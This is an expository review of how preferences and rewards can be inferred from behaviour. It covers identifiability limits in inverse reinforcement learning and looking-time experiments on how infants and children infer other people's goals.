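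Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state. If going straight home is assumed to be worth 5 and coming home from the gym 8, the gym itself must be worth 0. If those assumptions are wrong, the resulting reward function still fits the behaviour perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the fit.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

We can advise the man this evening without knowing why he likes going to the gym, because the recommendation in both columns is to go. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test, by which an ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. The paper also works out what several kinds of data leave open when the environment stays the same.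 The table gives some of its results, assuming unlimited data.

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisily rational choices in every state | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among the possible results of an action |
| The exact total reward of each complete course of action | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and rewards for steps that the agent can never reach |
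| Noisy comparisons between complete courses of action | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps that the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of any length | Only the rewards for steps that cannot happen |

The last row suggests a way to settle the gym case. An observer could ask the man to compare just the trip to the gym with just the trip home. With enough answers, the observer could learn what films of whole evenings cannot show. This works only if he makes mistakes in the way the model assumes, more often when the options are closer in value. Error-free answers would only show how he ranks the options.

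Rawat and Rust describe a successful application that did not require a unique reward function. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate the route preferences of Google Maps users with a 360-million-parameter model, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. This is a favourable case because the recommendations concern the same kind of decision as the data.

The ambiguity matters when conditions change. Suppose the gym closes for repairs, so that anyone who sets out for it ends up at home. If the man goes for the feeling afterwards, setting out is now worth 0 and he will go straight home. But a program that had attached a reward of 9 to setting out for the gym would predict that he still goes, and might book him a taxi there.

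Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the effects of actions differ in even one state, or the discount factor differs at all, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour can disagree about the new situation as much as any two reward functions can. This worst case includes bizarre reward functions that most people would dismiss, such as one that rewards locked doors, but an observer needs knowledge beyond the behaviour to rule them out.

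Rawat and Rust cite proofs that certain questions about changed conditions have the same answer under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour, so some predictions remain safe. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only for a reward function that leads the players to respond to each other in approximately the same way as the exact one would. Even this is sometimes impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies.

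### Watching the same person under different conditions

A week of films made while the gym is closed would separate the two explanations, because only a man who enjoys setting out would still do it. A change in patience would also separate them. With a discount factor of 0.5, the gym is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to the man who goes for the feeling afterwards, so he prefers to go straight home. It is worth 9 − 0.5 × 2 = 8 to the man who enjoys setting out, so he still goes.

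Cao and colleagues prove more generally that the reward function is identifiable up to a constant if an observer knows how agents with that reward function behave under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Adding a constant to every reward changes no decision. In practice, the two settings need to differ substantially, or small errors in measuring behaviour become large errors in the inferred rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an experimenter who can change the effects of actions at will needs few experiments, and that the number grows only logarithmically.

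Researchers can rarely do this with people, because they can't set a man's patience to 0.5 for a week. They could compare him with a less patient colleague instead, but they would have to assume that both men value the gym equally, which is part of what they want to find out.

People who are still learning provide another kind of variation. If two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random, someone who knows the buttons are equivalent will press either, which reveals nothing about the fruit they prefer. But someone who doesn't know this will tend to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like. Giles and Chan (2020) tested this idea in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, using simulated agents and four reward functions that differed only by potential shaping. An agent with settled habits gave no information about which function was the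 true one. When the agent was learning and β was 5, the observer became practically certain of the right function.

The observer has to know that the agent is learning. In another of Giles and Chan's simulations, there were 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who assumed the agent had settled habits gave the true function a probability of barely more than 4%. An observer who knew the agent was learning, but was wrong about how, usually did much better.

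### Preferences or irrationality

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how the person turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

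Some absurd pairs of reward function and planner fit the behaviour of the man in the office perfectly. He may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. He may get a reward for doing exactly what he does. Or he may want to be unfit and lonely, but be so consistently bad at getting what he wants that he ends up healthy. In general, reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged, just as multiplying two numbers by −1 leaves their product unchanged.

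Observing the person in more environments does not help, because each pair of planner and reward function can account for what he does in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly how the person would act in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits his behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function, consistent with his behaviour, under which its choices are at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make.

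Scientists usually deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure how complex a pair is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Any pair that fits also produces the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs add little to that behaviour, so they are among the simplest that fit. For example, "He follows this routine and wants nothing" takes only a description of the routine and a few extra lines of code. Reversing both parts of a pair adds only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

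The strength of this result depends on the choice of programming language and on what counts as "about as simple". A program's length varies with the language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible description of a person takes up a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but rely on intuition to decide which ones those are. "About as simple" also allows a small difference in length, which can matter a lot. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference would make one pair about a thousand times as likely as the other. The theorem does not establish which pair that would be.

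Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that a sensible description has to specify how strong each bias is, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle which choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about that across cultures and with their own earlier judgements. If the conjecture is false, the sensible description may be as simple as the absurd ones, but simplicity would still not single it out.

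Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help much. Taking running time into account leaves the routine-follower as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the standard absurd pairs, but not mixtures that use one absurd explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need extra assumptions about people, called normative assumptions. Since people often agree about what others want, they must share some of these assumptions. Excluding the absurd pairs takes more than one. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, the man does not want to be unfit. But he could still simply want to do whatever he does, because then he would succeed every time. To exclude that, the observer has to assume something about the kinds of things people want.

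*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the argument and proposes training a program to infer rewards from examples of people's behaviour on tasks with known rewards. The program can then learn to account for systematic mistakes that nobody described to it. The method only works if people make similar mistakes on tasks where the reward is unknown.

Skalse and Abate examined how accurate the assumptions need to be. The model of noisy rationality can be wrong about the person's mistakes and still identify the best actions, as long as the person takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. It is sensitive to wrong assumptions about patience. Suppose the observer knows that going straight home is worth 5 to the man and that the gym itself is worth 0. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the man's behaviour implies that the feeling afterwards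 is worth 8. If his true discount factor is 0.5, the feeling is worth 14.4. A method with a wrong model of the person can still return a precise answer, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) acknowledges, but that answer need not be the person's own reward function.

### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) made more specific assumptions about how people go wrong. Its model covers agents who may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation. Such agents divide the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. This makes them change their minds. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes they take the $100. *Naive* agents don't foresee this, while *sophisticated* agents do and plan around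 it.

In one example, a woman takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but turns off just before it and eats at a doughnut shop. She passed up a closer branch of the same shop at the start, so her route makes little sense whichever place she preferred. Temptation would explain it if she wanted the café until she was near the doughnuts. But she may not have known the closer branch was open, or she may prefer the doughnuts at the branch she chose. Whether she would rather have eaten at the café depends on which explanation is right.

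In another example, someone takes a longer route to a vegetarian café. A sophisticated agent would do this to avoid being tempted by the doughnut shop on the shorter route. But if a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the person may have gone there first, not knowing it was closed, and settled for the café as a second choice.

Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the first route in their own words, and 40 to explain the second. People gave the same range of explanations as the program. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, which the program also rated lower. In a separate experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew which places were open, and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They favoured explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it.

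Even with more films, an agent's most frequent choice can also be misleading. The researchers showed 50 people three trips by the same agent, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café by the long route. The program, which accounted for temptation, gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A program that ignored temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The human figure had a margin of error of seven percentage points, so it may not reflect a real majority. The agent was fictional, so the experiment shows that people consider temptation when they infer preferences, but not that they infer them correctly.

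Beliefs and preferences are hard to separate because a change in one can offset a change in the other, leaving behaviour the same. An observer who knows one of them can infer the other. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed the players wanted to win and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. Without such knowledge, the agent's beliefs may also be only partly identifiable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem.

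### What a snapshot inherits and what it adds

Any ambiguity that remains after unlimited film also remains in a photograph. If two explanations assign the same probability to every action, they also assign the same probability to every path, and therefore to the photograph, whose likelihood is a sum over paths. No number of photographs of the man at the gym will show whether he enjoys being there, or rule out that he wants ill health and is incompetent at pursuing it. More film can help to distinguish temptation from false beliefs, but a photograph of the woman eating a doughnut does not show the detour that made temptation plausible.

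A photograph is also consistent with a reward function that values only the exact state it shows, but a film of someone passing straight through that state is evidence against that reward function.

An observer with only a photograph may also not know where the person started, as in the corridor, or how much time has passed. Suppose a careless family has a 1% chance each day of breaking the vase in the hallway, and a careful family never breaks it. A photograph of the unbroken vase is almost no evidence about the family if they moved in yesterday, but the same photograph favours their being careful by about 20 to 1 if they moved in 300 days ago.

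The observer may also not know what the alternatives were. This is a problem for films too, and Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which a wrong assumption about the options had catastrophic effects on the inference. But a film often shows some of the options. Suppose the man would choose the gym on nine evenings in ten if he likes it and on one in ten if he doesn't. If he could have gone home, a photograph of him at the gym favours the view that he likes it by 9 to 1. If there is an even chance that a bus strike left him no other option, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1. A film that shows him walking past a waiting bus restores it to 9 to 1, because he could have taken the bus home.

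## Experiments in which infants watch an action

If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, people can agree about what others want only because they share assumptions about how goals lead to behaviour. Psychologists have looked for early forms of these assumptions in infants, who have had little time to learn about people and cannot yet perform most of the actions they see. Infants can't answer questions, so researchers usually measure how long they look at things.

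### The looking-time method

In the *looking-time method*, researchers infer what infants expected from how long they look at an event that breaks the expectation. The infant sits on a parent's lap or in a car seat, facing a stage or a screen. An actor or an animated figure performs an action and then stays still. Someone who can see the infant's face, but not the stage, times how long the infant looks. The trial ends when the infant has looked away for about two seconds, or when a time limit runs out.

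The researchers then repeat the action until the infant loses interest, a procedure called *habituation*. They commonly stop once the infant looks for at most half as long as at the start, or after 12 or 14 trials if that hasn't happened by then. Other researchers show the action a fixed number of times, which they call *familiarisation*.

Next, the researchers change the scene, for example by swapping two toys, and often show it once with nobody acting. In some of the test trials that follow, the agent does what an infant who had inferred its goal would expect, and in others it does something else. Half of the infants see the expected event first, and half see the unexpected one first. If infants look longer on average at the unexpected event, the researchers conclude that the infants had inferred the goal.

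Infants have usually seen between four and fourteen action sequences before the test, so these experiments reveal little about what infants can infer from a single film. During the measurement, the infant is often looking at a motionless scene, such as a hand resting on a ball, that would surprise only someone who remembers the earlier films.

### Reaching for one of two toys

*Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach* (Woodward, 1998) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Infants of six and nine months repeatedly watched a hand reach for and grasp one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. After the infants had habituated, the experimenters swapped the toys. The hand then reached either right, along a new path, for the bear or left, along the old path, for the ball. Infants looked longer when it reached for the ball, even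 though that movement was familiar. They did not show this pattern when an inanimate object made similar movements in place of the hand.

Other researchers have since obtained the effect with different actions. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) list versions in which the agent picks up the object and others in which the whole agent moves to the object instead of reaching for it.

The repeated reach does not show that the actor wants the bear, because it would look the same if the actor wanted to touch whatever was on the left. If an infant initially considers the two goals equally likely, even fourteen repetitions leave the odds at 1 to 1, since each reach is equally likely under either goal. An infant who concludes that the goal is the bear must already have assumed that people usually reach for particular things.

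*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) tested whether three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for objects, lack this assumption but can still learn from better evidence. In the videos, the objects changed colour and a bell rang when the actor touched one of them. The table shows average looking times in seconds during the test.

| What the actor did before the test | Infants | Reach for a different object | Reach to a different place |
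|---|---|---|---|
| Reached for one object in one place | 20 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Reached for one object in two places | 24 | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Reached for two objects in one place | 24 | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| The same, but then changed seats before the test | 24 | 9.3 | 15.0 |

When the reaches never varied, the infants had no preference. They looked longer when the hand reached for a different object after seeing it reach for the same object in two places, and when it reached somewhere else after seeing it reach to the same place for two different objects. The result in the last row rules out an explanation in which infants had learned only a particular arm movement, since both test reaches followed new paths.

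In a fifth experiment, the actor's hand fell passively on the objects instead of reaching for them, and infants didn't make this inference. Paying attention to contact between a hand and an object therefore doesn't seem to be enough for infants to make it.

Infants varied a lot, with standard deviations often as large as the averages. Because of the pandemic, the first experiment took place in a laboratory and the others over video calls, so the settings differed as well as the evidence. But the second and third experiments shared a procedure, and the infants' preferences reversed as predicted. Even at three months, infants appear to learn more from a few varied actions than from many identical ones.

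### A detour around a barrier that disappears

Inverse planning also requires the observer to assume that agents pursue their goals fairly efficiently. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether infants make this assumption. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched an animated figure jump over a barrier to reach another figure. Once the barrier was removed, they looked longer when the figure still jumped than when it went straight to its goal, even though the straight path was new to them. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) reports the same finding in nine-month-olds.

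Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, used a similar design with 152 three-month-olds. An actor reached over a barrier to a ball, always adjusting the reach to the barrier's height. In the test there was no barrier, and the actor reached for the ball either directly or in the same curve as before. These are the average looking times in seconds:

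| What the infants saw | Infants | Curved reach | Direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gloved hand picks up the ball | 20 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| A bare hand picks up the ball | 20 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| A gloved hand touches the ball, which lights up | 20 | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| The same, but the barrier was never in the way | 20 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| The ball lights up half a second late, with the hand 2 cm away | 20 | 15.3 | 16.4 |
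| Repeat: the ball lights up on contact | 26 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Repeat: the ball lights up late, without contact | 26 | 11.4 | 12.9 |

Infants looked clearly longer at the needless curve only when the hand seemed to change the ball by touching it. The results were weaker when the hand picked up the ball. Liu and colleagues suggest that lifting is hard for a three-month-old to understand because grip and weight are invisible, whereas the cause is obvious when a ball lights up on contact. In the fourth row, the hand had been making unnecessary curves from the start, and infants slightly preferred the direct reach, so a general liking for curved movements does not explain the main result.

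The last two rows show the results of a direct replication. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and nobody running the sessions knew which videos an infant was watching. The researchers found the original pattern again, with a larger difference in the contact condition.

Liu and colleagues mention another explanation, which a reviewer suggested. In the curved test reach, the hand passes over the spot where the barrier used to be, and infants may simply notice that something is missing from a familiar path. They would then be tracking obstacles without expecting people to save effort. The 2019 experiments cannot rule this out. The evidence that infants consider effort is better at six months, because infants of that age expect an agent to take the least curved path available even when an obstacle remains.

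### Inferring how much a goal is worth

A detour also shows that the agent thinks the goal is worth the extra effort. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tests whether infants use this information to work out which of two goals an agent values more.

In the first experiment, an animated circle could join either a square or a triangle by jumping over a wall. The circle jumped a low wall to reach the square but refused a medium one. It jumped a medium wall to reach the triangle but refused a high one. Under the assumptions used earlier for the corridor with two boxes, this means

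cost of low wall ≤ value of square ≤ cost of medium wall ≤ value of triangle ≤ cost of high wall

so the triangle is worth at least as much as the square. The two medium walls are the crucial evidence, because the circle faced the same obstacle in both cases and behaved differently.

In the test, the circle stood on level ground between the square and the triangle, then went to one of them. The infants had never seen it choose between the two. The circle had approached each equally often, and every jump had lasted the same time, so infants could not have relied on counting visits or comparing durations.

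The second experiment replaced the walls with ramps of different steepness, and the third used gaps of different widths. Before the third experiment began, infants saw a ball roll into each gap and shatter. Looking times are again in seconds:

| Obstacle | Infants | Agent chooses the lower-value goal | Agent chooses the higher-value goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 24 | 28.4 | 21.8 |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 | 27.1 |
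| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 | 17.5 |

In all three experiments, infants looked longer when the agent chose the goal it had been less willing to work for. No single visible feature explains all the results, because crossing a gap does not require climbing higher and the ramp experiment controlled for distance and speed. Liu and colleagues compared several computational models, and only the one that weighed an abstract cost against an abstract reward accounted for both these findings and several earlier ones.

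A simpler rule would also predict the results, namely that the agent will go to whichever goal it crossed the bigger obstacle to reach. The experiments show that infants can apply some such rule to walls, ramps and gaps, but not that they represent effort and reward as separate quantities. They also don't show that infants infer how much more the agent values the triangle, because the test only requires infants to rank two goals.

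These infants needed a more varied set of films than the infants in Woodward's experiment. For each of the two goals, they saw the agent succeed in some films and give up in others, with different amounts of effort required.

### Whether infants need to see a choice

In Woodward's design, the actor passes over one toy each time to get the other. In 2005, Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon reported an experiment in which infants of five and a half months first saw a self-propelled box approach the only object on the stage, so the box had nothing to pass over. When the researchers added a second object, infants did not seem to expect the box to keep approaching the first one. Other experiments found the same result in infants aged three and a half to twelve and a half months, with human agents as well as boxes.

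Luo and Baillargeon propose that infants do recognise the box's goal but can't predict what it will do when a new option appears. The box might have preferred the second object if it had been there from the beginning. This reasoning would be sound, since someone who takes an apple from an otherwise empty bowl has not shown that they prefer apples to pears.

In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate (2012) argue that infants who reasoned this way could rarely use what they know about goals. An observer who sees someone chase a friend into a crowd should still expect the chase to continue, even without knowing how the chaser feels about everyone else. Hernik and Southgate suspected that infants in the one-object experiments had not recognised a goal in the first place, and that a different clue might help them recognise one.

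Nine-month-olds watched a red block go round a brick wall to reach a lone object. They saw this four times, with walls of three different widths, and the block's detour always matched the width of the wall. For the test, the object moved to the other side and a new object took its place. Infants looked for 10.8 seconds on average when the block went to the new object, and for 7.4 seconds when it went to the old one. Twelve of the 16 infants looked longer when it went to the new object.

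A second group of 16 saw the block take the same paths with no wall, and looked for 5.1 and 6.0 seconds. A third group saw a wall too short to require such a wide detour, and looked for 7.6 and 9.7 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. The third group tests another explanation for the first group's result, that the infants might have thought the block was choosing the object over the wall. If so, the short wall should have produced a similar difference in looking times.

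The experiment is good evidence that nine-month-olds can expect an agent to keep its goal even if they haven't seen the agent reject an alternative. Hernik and Southgate conclude that seeing a choice helps infants recognise a goal, but that infants don't need to know the agent's preferences to use a goal they have already recognised. Each group had only 16 infants, so the result needs to be replicated with larger groups.

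Infants do not seem to infer a goal from a straight approach to a lone object, even though no path is more efficient. Hernik and Southgate's explanation is that a straight path does not show the agent adapting to its surroundings. A block that drifts in a straight line might end up beside an object by accident, but one that repeatedly goes around walls of different widths and reaches the same object probably isn't drifting. Their two comparison groups don't test this explanation, because both saw needless detours rather than a direct approach.

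Seeing a choice may not always be enough either. In *Goal representation in the infant brain*, Southgate, Begus and colleagues (2014) cite evidence that infants fail to see a goal in an inefficient action towards one of two objects. They also mention experiments in which infants recognised a goal without seeing the action repeated. Infants probably use several clues, and the dispute is now mostly about which matter most and how they combine.

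### Own experience or general clues

Many psychologists have proposed that infants learn to understand other people's actions by performing the same actions. Evidence for this comes from a study in which Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham put Velcro "sticky mittens" on three-month-olds and let them swat at toys that stuck to the mittens. After a few minutes, the infants responded to Woodward's test as older infants do, while infants without the training showed no preference. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, add that watching someone else use the mittens did not have the same effect.

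Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, taught 80 nine-month-olds to pull a toy towards them with a cane. In a separate task, an experimenter hooked a cane around one of two toys without moving it, then let the infant pick a toy. An infant who understood that the experimenter wanted the toy, and was not just handling the cane, should tend to pick the same toy. Infants trained before this task did better than those trained afterwards. The benefit was greatest for infants whose parents had reported weaker skills at this kind of problem. Among infants without prior training, those with stronger skills did better.

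Chung and colleagues' result shows that practice helps, but not which part of the practice matters. Infants who train with a cane feel themselves pulling it and also see that it can bring a toy closer. The comparison group had experienced neither when it took the test. An earlier experiment with ten-month-olds separated the two, and only the infants who had used the cane themselves understood another person's goal. Even so, Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, point out that active practice provides extra information about causes and regularities, which might be responsible for the improvement.

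The rival view is that infants look for general signs of a goal, such as an agent moving by itself, adjusting its path to obstacles, or causing a visible change. This view explains why infants attribute goals to animated shapes, and to hands that move in ways no human hand could. It also fits the results with untrained three-month-olds described above. Woo and colleagues add a conceptual difficulty for the motor account, which must explain how infants come to understand their own goals if they experience only sensations of light, sound and movement.

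Mitten training helps infants only if the actor wears the same mittens and handles the same objects, which suggests they have learned something narrower than what a goal is. But after practising only direct reaches, infants also respond appropriately to detours around a barrier, which they can't have learned from the mittens. Liu and colleagues (2019) suggest that the training works by making a cause obvious, because a toy sticks to the mitten and moves as soon as the two touch.

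*Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2023) reanalysed the original data from 650 infants too young to reach for objects, covering 30 conditions in eight articles. What infants understood depended most on whether the action had an observable effect upon contact and whether it gave unambiguous evidence of the actor's goal. This supports the view that infants rely on general clues, although it does not rule out a smaller contribution from their own experience.

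The hand's appearance can matter too. In *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, Guajardo and Woodward found that infants of seven and twelve months treated a bare hand's grasp as goal-directed but not a gloved hand's. Both accounts can explain this, since a gloved hand looks less like the infant's own and less like part of a living thing.

### Associations and novelty

On a more sceptical reading, infants don't infer goals at all. After seeing a hand on a bear ten times, an infant may simply associate the two, and so look longer when the hand is on a ball. *What do infants understand of others' action* (2014) argues that "action understanding" is a label for various mechanisms of association and prediction, which researchers should distinguish.

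In a 2009 review, Woodward replied that such explanations predict the wrong pattern. If only contact between two things mattered, infants' responses wouldn't depend on whether the agent seemed animate or the action purposeful, but they do. The experiment by Woo and colleagues with a passively falling hand supports the same conclusion for younger infants. Associations could still explain the results if infants find a purposeful reach more interesting and so remember its target better, but this explanation requires infants to distinguish purposeful actions from other movements.

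Infants generally look longer at new things, but sometimes they prefer familiar ones. *ManyBabies 5*, a multi-laboratory collaboration, set out to test the theory that this depends on the infant's age, how long the infant has already looked and how difficult the material is. In the barrier experiments, the unexpected action, the curved reach, is also the familiar one, so an infant who had not yet lost interest in it might look longer at it for that reason alone. The best safeguard against this is a control group that sees the same movements without the same reason for them, as in the fourth row of the table of curved and direct reaches.

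Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, examined the problem across 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. Some of the studies were about agents and goals, and others about physical objects, such as a ball that floats in mid-air. For each study, they calculated two differences:

surprise effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

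visual novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last event before the test

The surprise effect averaged 2.1 seconds and the visual novelty effect averaged 1.7 seconds. In standardised units, both were small, at 0.29 and 0.24. Different factors influenced the two effects, which would not be expected if surprise were just another response to visual novelty. Habituating infants, instead of showing them a fixed number of trials, increased the response to visual novelty but not to surprise. The surprise effect was smaller in studies with older infants, while the visual novelty effect did not depend on age.

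This is the best available evidence that infants' expectations affect how long they look. The average of 2.1 seconds may be too high, because one statistical test suggested that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, though another test found no sign of this. The average also includes the studies about physical objects, so it does not apply to goal inference alone.

### The content and accuracy of the inference

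Infants may notice a change of goal without looking longer at the event. Southgate and colleagues measured brain activity in 18 nine-month-olds by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. The infants saw a red cone go round a barrier twice to collect one of two shapes, and then either collect the same shape again or switch to the other one. An area towards the front of the left parietal cortex was more active when the cone switched. A similar area responds to changes of goal in adults. But the infants looked at both events about equally long. Equal looking times in other experiments, such as those with a single object, are therefore weak evidence that infants had not recognised a goal.

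A difference in looking times shows that infants, on average, distinguished two events. Researchers have to vary the events to work out why. The three-month-olds' results make sense if infants can tell an object goal from a place goal, because only the earlier reaches differed. It is much harder to establish whether infants think the agent wants anything. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* illustrates the distinction with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road, "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side". The paper argues that infants start with the first kind of explanation, which mentions only the action, its outcome and the circumstances, and add mental states later. Both kinds of explanation lead to the same expectations in the barrier experiments.

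Most of these experiments can't show whether infants infer goals correctly, because the agents are cartoons or actors following a script, so there are no real preferences to check the inference against. The doughnut-shop experiments with adults have the same limitation.

Eye movements during an action come closer to testing accuracy, because an infant who looks ahead can look at the wrong place. Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025), in *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, recorded where 104 twelve-month-olds looked while an adult took a hat off a toy pig and put it back on, four times in a row. The infants tended to look at the top of the pig's head before the hat got there. Those who looked ahead sooner were more likely to imitate the action afterwards, although differences in general cognitive development partly explained the link. The infants' predictions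 were correct, but they had seen the hat on the pig's head before the demonstration, so they could have predicted where it would go without knowing why anyone would put it there.

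## Experiments in which children see only an outcome or a trace

The infants who watched the toy pig had seen its hat in place before the demonstration, so seeing that outcome may have helped them as much as seeing the actions did. In other experiments, researchers hide the agent, the action or the result and test what children can still infer. A child who finds only a trace has to infer that someone was there, what they did, and what they wanted or knew. Infants can infer that someone was there in some circumstances before their first birthday. The evidence that children can infer what the person did, wanted or knew comes mainly from older children.

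### Inferring a hidden agent from a moving object

Adults who see a shoe fly over a garden fence assume that someone threw it. Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005), in *Secret Agents*, tested whether infants make the same assumption. Forty twelve-month-olds first played with a red beanbag so they could learn that it did not move by itself. Each infant then watched the beanbag fly over a wall and land in the middle of a small stage, always from the same side. An experimenter in a black glove, hidden behind a curtain, threw it.

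After up to ten throws, the test began. The beanbag landed as before, and then a bare hand came onto the stage from either the side the beanbag had come from or the opposite side. Infants who had inferred a hidden thrower should be more surprised when the hand came from the opposite side. For half of the infants, a toy train rolled in instead. The table shows average looking times in seconds for this experiment and two others.

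| Moving object | What appeared | Age | Infants | Same side | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beanbag | Hand | 12 months | 20 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Beanbag | Toy train | 12 months | 20 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Self-propelled puppet | Hand | 12 months | 16 | 14.5 | 12.1 |
| Beanbag | Hand | 10 months | 40 | 8.4 | 10.5 |

Sixteen of the 20 infants in the first row looked longer when the hand came from the opposite side. Infants who saw the train had no preference, so infants did not simply expect everything to come from one direction.

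The puppet was a furry creature with eyes, and infants had watched it jump across the stage by itself. It could get over the wall without being thrown, and these infants did not look longer when the hand came from the opposite side. Half of the ten-month-olds had only looked at the beanbag beforehand, while the others had handled it. Both groups responded similarly, which makes it unlikely that infants had merely learned to associate hands with beanbags during the session.

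The train took about a second longer to appear than the hand, but Saxe and colleagues report that a follow-up without this difference found the same pattern. The puppet experiment is weaker evidence because it had only 16 infants, and the comparison with the beanbag group was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007) report in *Knowing who dunnit* that seven-month-olds also infer a hidden agent.

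The infants had more information than a snapshot would give them, because they saw the beanbag moving and its direction showed where the thrower must be. If the beanbag had been lying on the stage from the start, they could not have known which side to expect a hand on.

Saxe and colleagues also leave open what kind of cause the infants expected. Hands are the right shape for throwing a beanbag, and infants often see them move things. Infants of this age also treat hands as having goals. Any of these facts could explain why a hand seemed a more likely cause than a train, but only the last involves a goal. An infant could expect a thrower on the left without inferring the thrower's goal.

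Toddlers also seem to distinguish objects that start moving by themselves from objects that may have been pushed. In *Mind the Gap*, a block slid towards a base connected to a toy aeroplane, which sometimes lit up or moved. When the block was already moving as it came into view, toddlers looked longest if the aeroplane started without the block touching the base, or failed to start when it did touch. When they saw the block set off by itself, they did not distinguish these events. Hiding the start of the movement therefore helped them treat the block as a cause, perhaps because they could then suppose that someone had pushed it.

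### Order as evidence of an agent

A tidy row of blocks is a more typical trace, because nothing is moving any more. In 2010, Newman, Keil, Kuhlmeier and Wynn reported experiments on whether infants connect order with agents. The blog post *Making messes brings babies closer to people* (2014) describes the procedure. Seven- and twelve-month-old infants watched an animated ball roll towards blocks behind a screen. When the screen came down, the blocks had changed either from disordered to ordered or the reverse.

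Some infants saw a ball that had eyes and seemed to move by itself, while others saw an ordinary ball that rolled across without stopping. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the ordinary ball appeared to have tidied the blocks than when it appeared to have scattered them. With the ball that had eyes, they looked equally long at both outcomes. Seven-month-olds showed no systematic difference. A second experiment replaced the balls with a human hand and a mechanical claw, and infants again seemed to expect the claw to create disorder more readily than order.

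If infants thought that an agent could create either order or disorder, we would expect them to look equally long at both. People tidy blocks and also knock them over, so order is much stronger evidence for an agent than disorder is against one. Suppose a person leaves the blocks stacked half the time, while a rolling ball does so once in a thousand times. A stack then favours the person by 500 to 1, but a heap favours the ball by only about 2 to 1.

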